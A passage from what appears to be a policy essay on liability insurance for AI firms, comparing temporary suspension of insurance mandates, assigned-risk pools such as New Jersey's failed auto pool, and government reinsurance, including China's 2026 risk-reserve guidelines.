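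Suspending the duty to insure when cover is unavailable prevents an accidental ban on AI systems, but insurers may have left because the danger has grown. The regulator should first decide whether the systems that have lost their cover are safe enough to keep running. Any suspension should be short, and firms should still have to buy whatever cover they can get.

**Assigned-risk schemes** are common in American car insurance. An insurer with 30% of the market might have to take 30 out of every 100 drivers whom other insurers have refused. The main difficulty is setting premiums. Suppose 100 rejected AI firms cost insurers $300,000 each per year in claims and expenses but pay only $200,000. The scheme loses $10 million a year, and if insurers spread that loss across 1,000 other AI customers, each pays an extra $10,000. In the 1980s, New Jersey let its pool for drivers charge too little. The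 pool came to cover about half of the state's drivers and ran up a deficit of more than $3 billion, and the legislature voted in 1990 to close it.

If an AI scheme required only insurers that sell AI cover to take rejected firms, those insurers could avoid this duty by leaving the AI market. The duty would have to fall on all business liability insurers, as it could under the joint underwriting arrangement that Trout proposes as a last resort. The scheme should also be able to refuse firms that ignore basic safety conditions, or it would guarantee insurance to the most reckless firms.

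**Public reinsurance** brings insurers back into the market by limiting what they can lose. Suppose an insurer sells a $50 million policy and the government agrees to pay 80% of any loss above $10 million. The insurer's maximum loss falls to $18 million, so it might sell the policy more cheaply, or sell one it would otherwise have refused. But with less to lose, it also has much less reason to inspect the customer. China is moving in this direction for reasons of industrial policy. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies. CSIS notes that Chinese insurers face fewer lawsuits than American ones and that the state controls the largest of them, so the same policy would probably cost the United States more.
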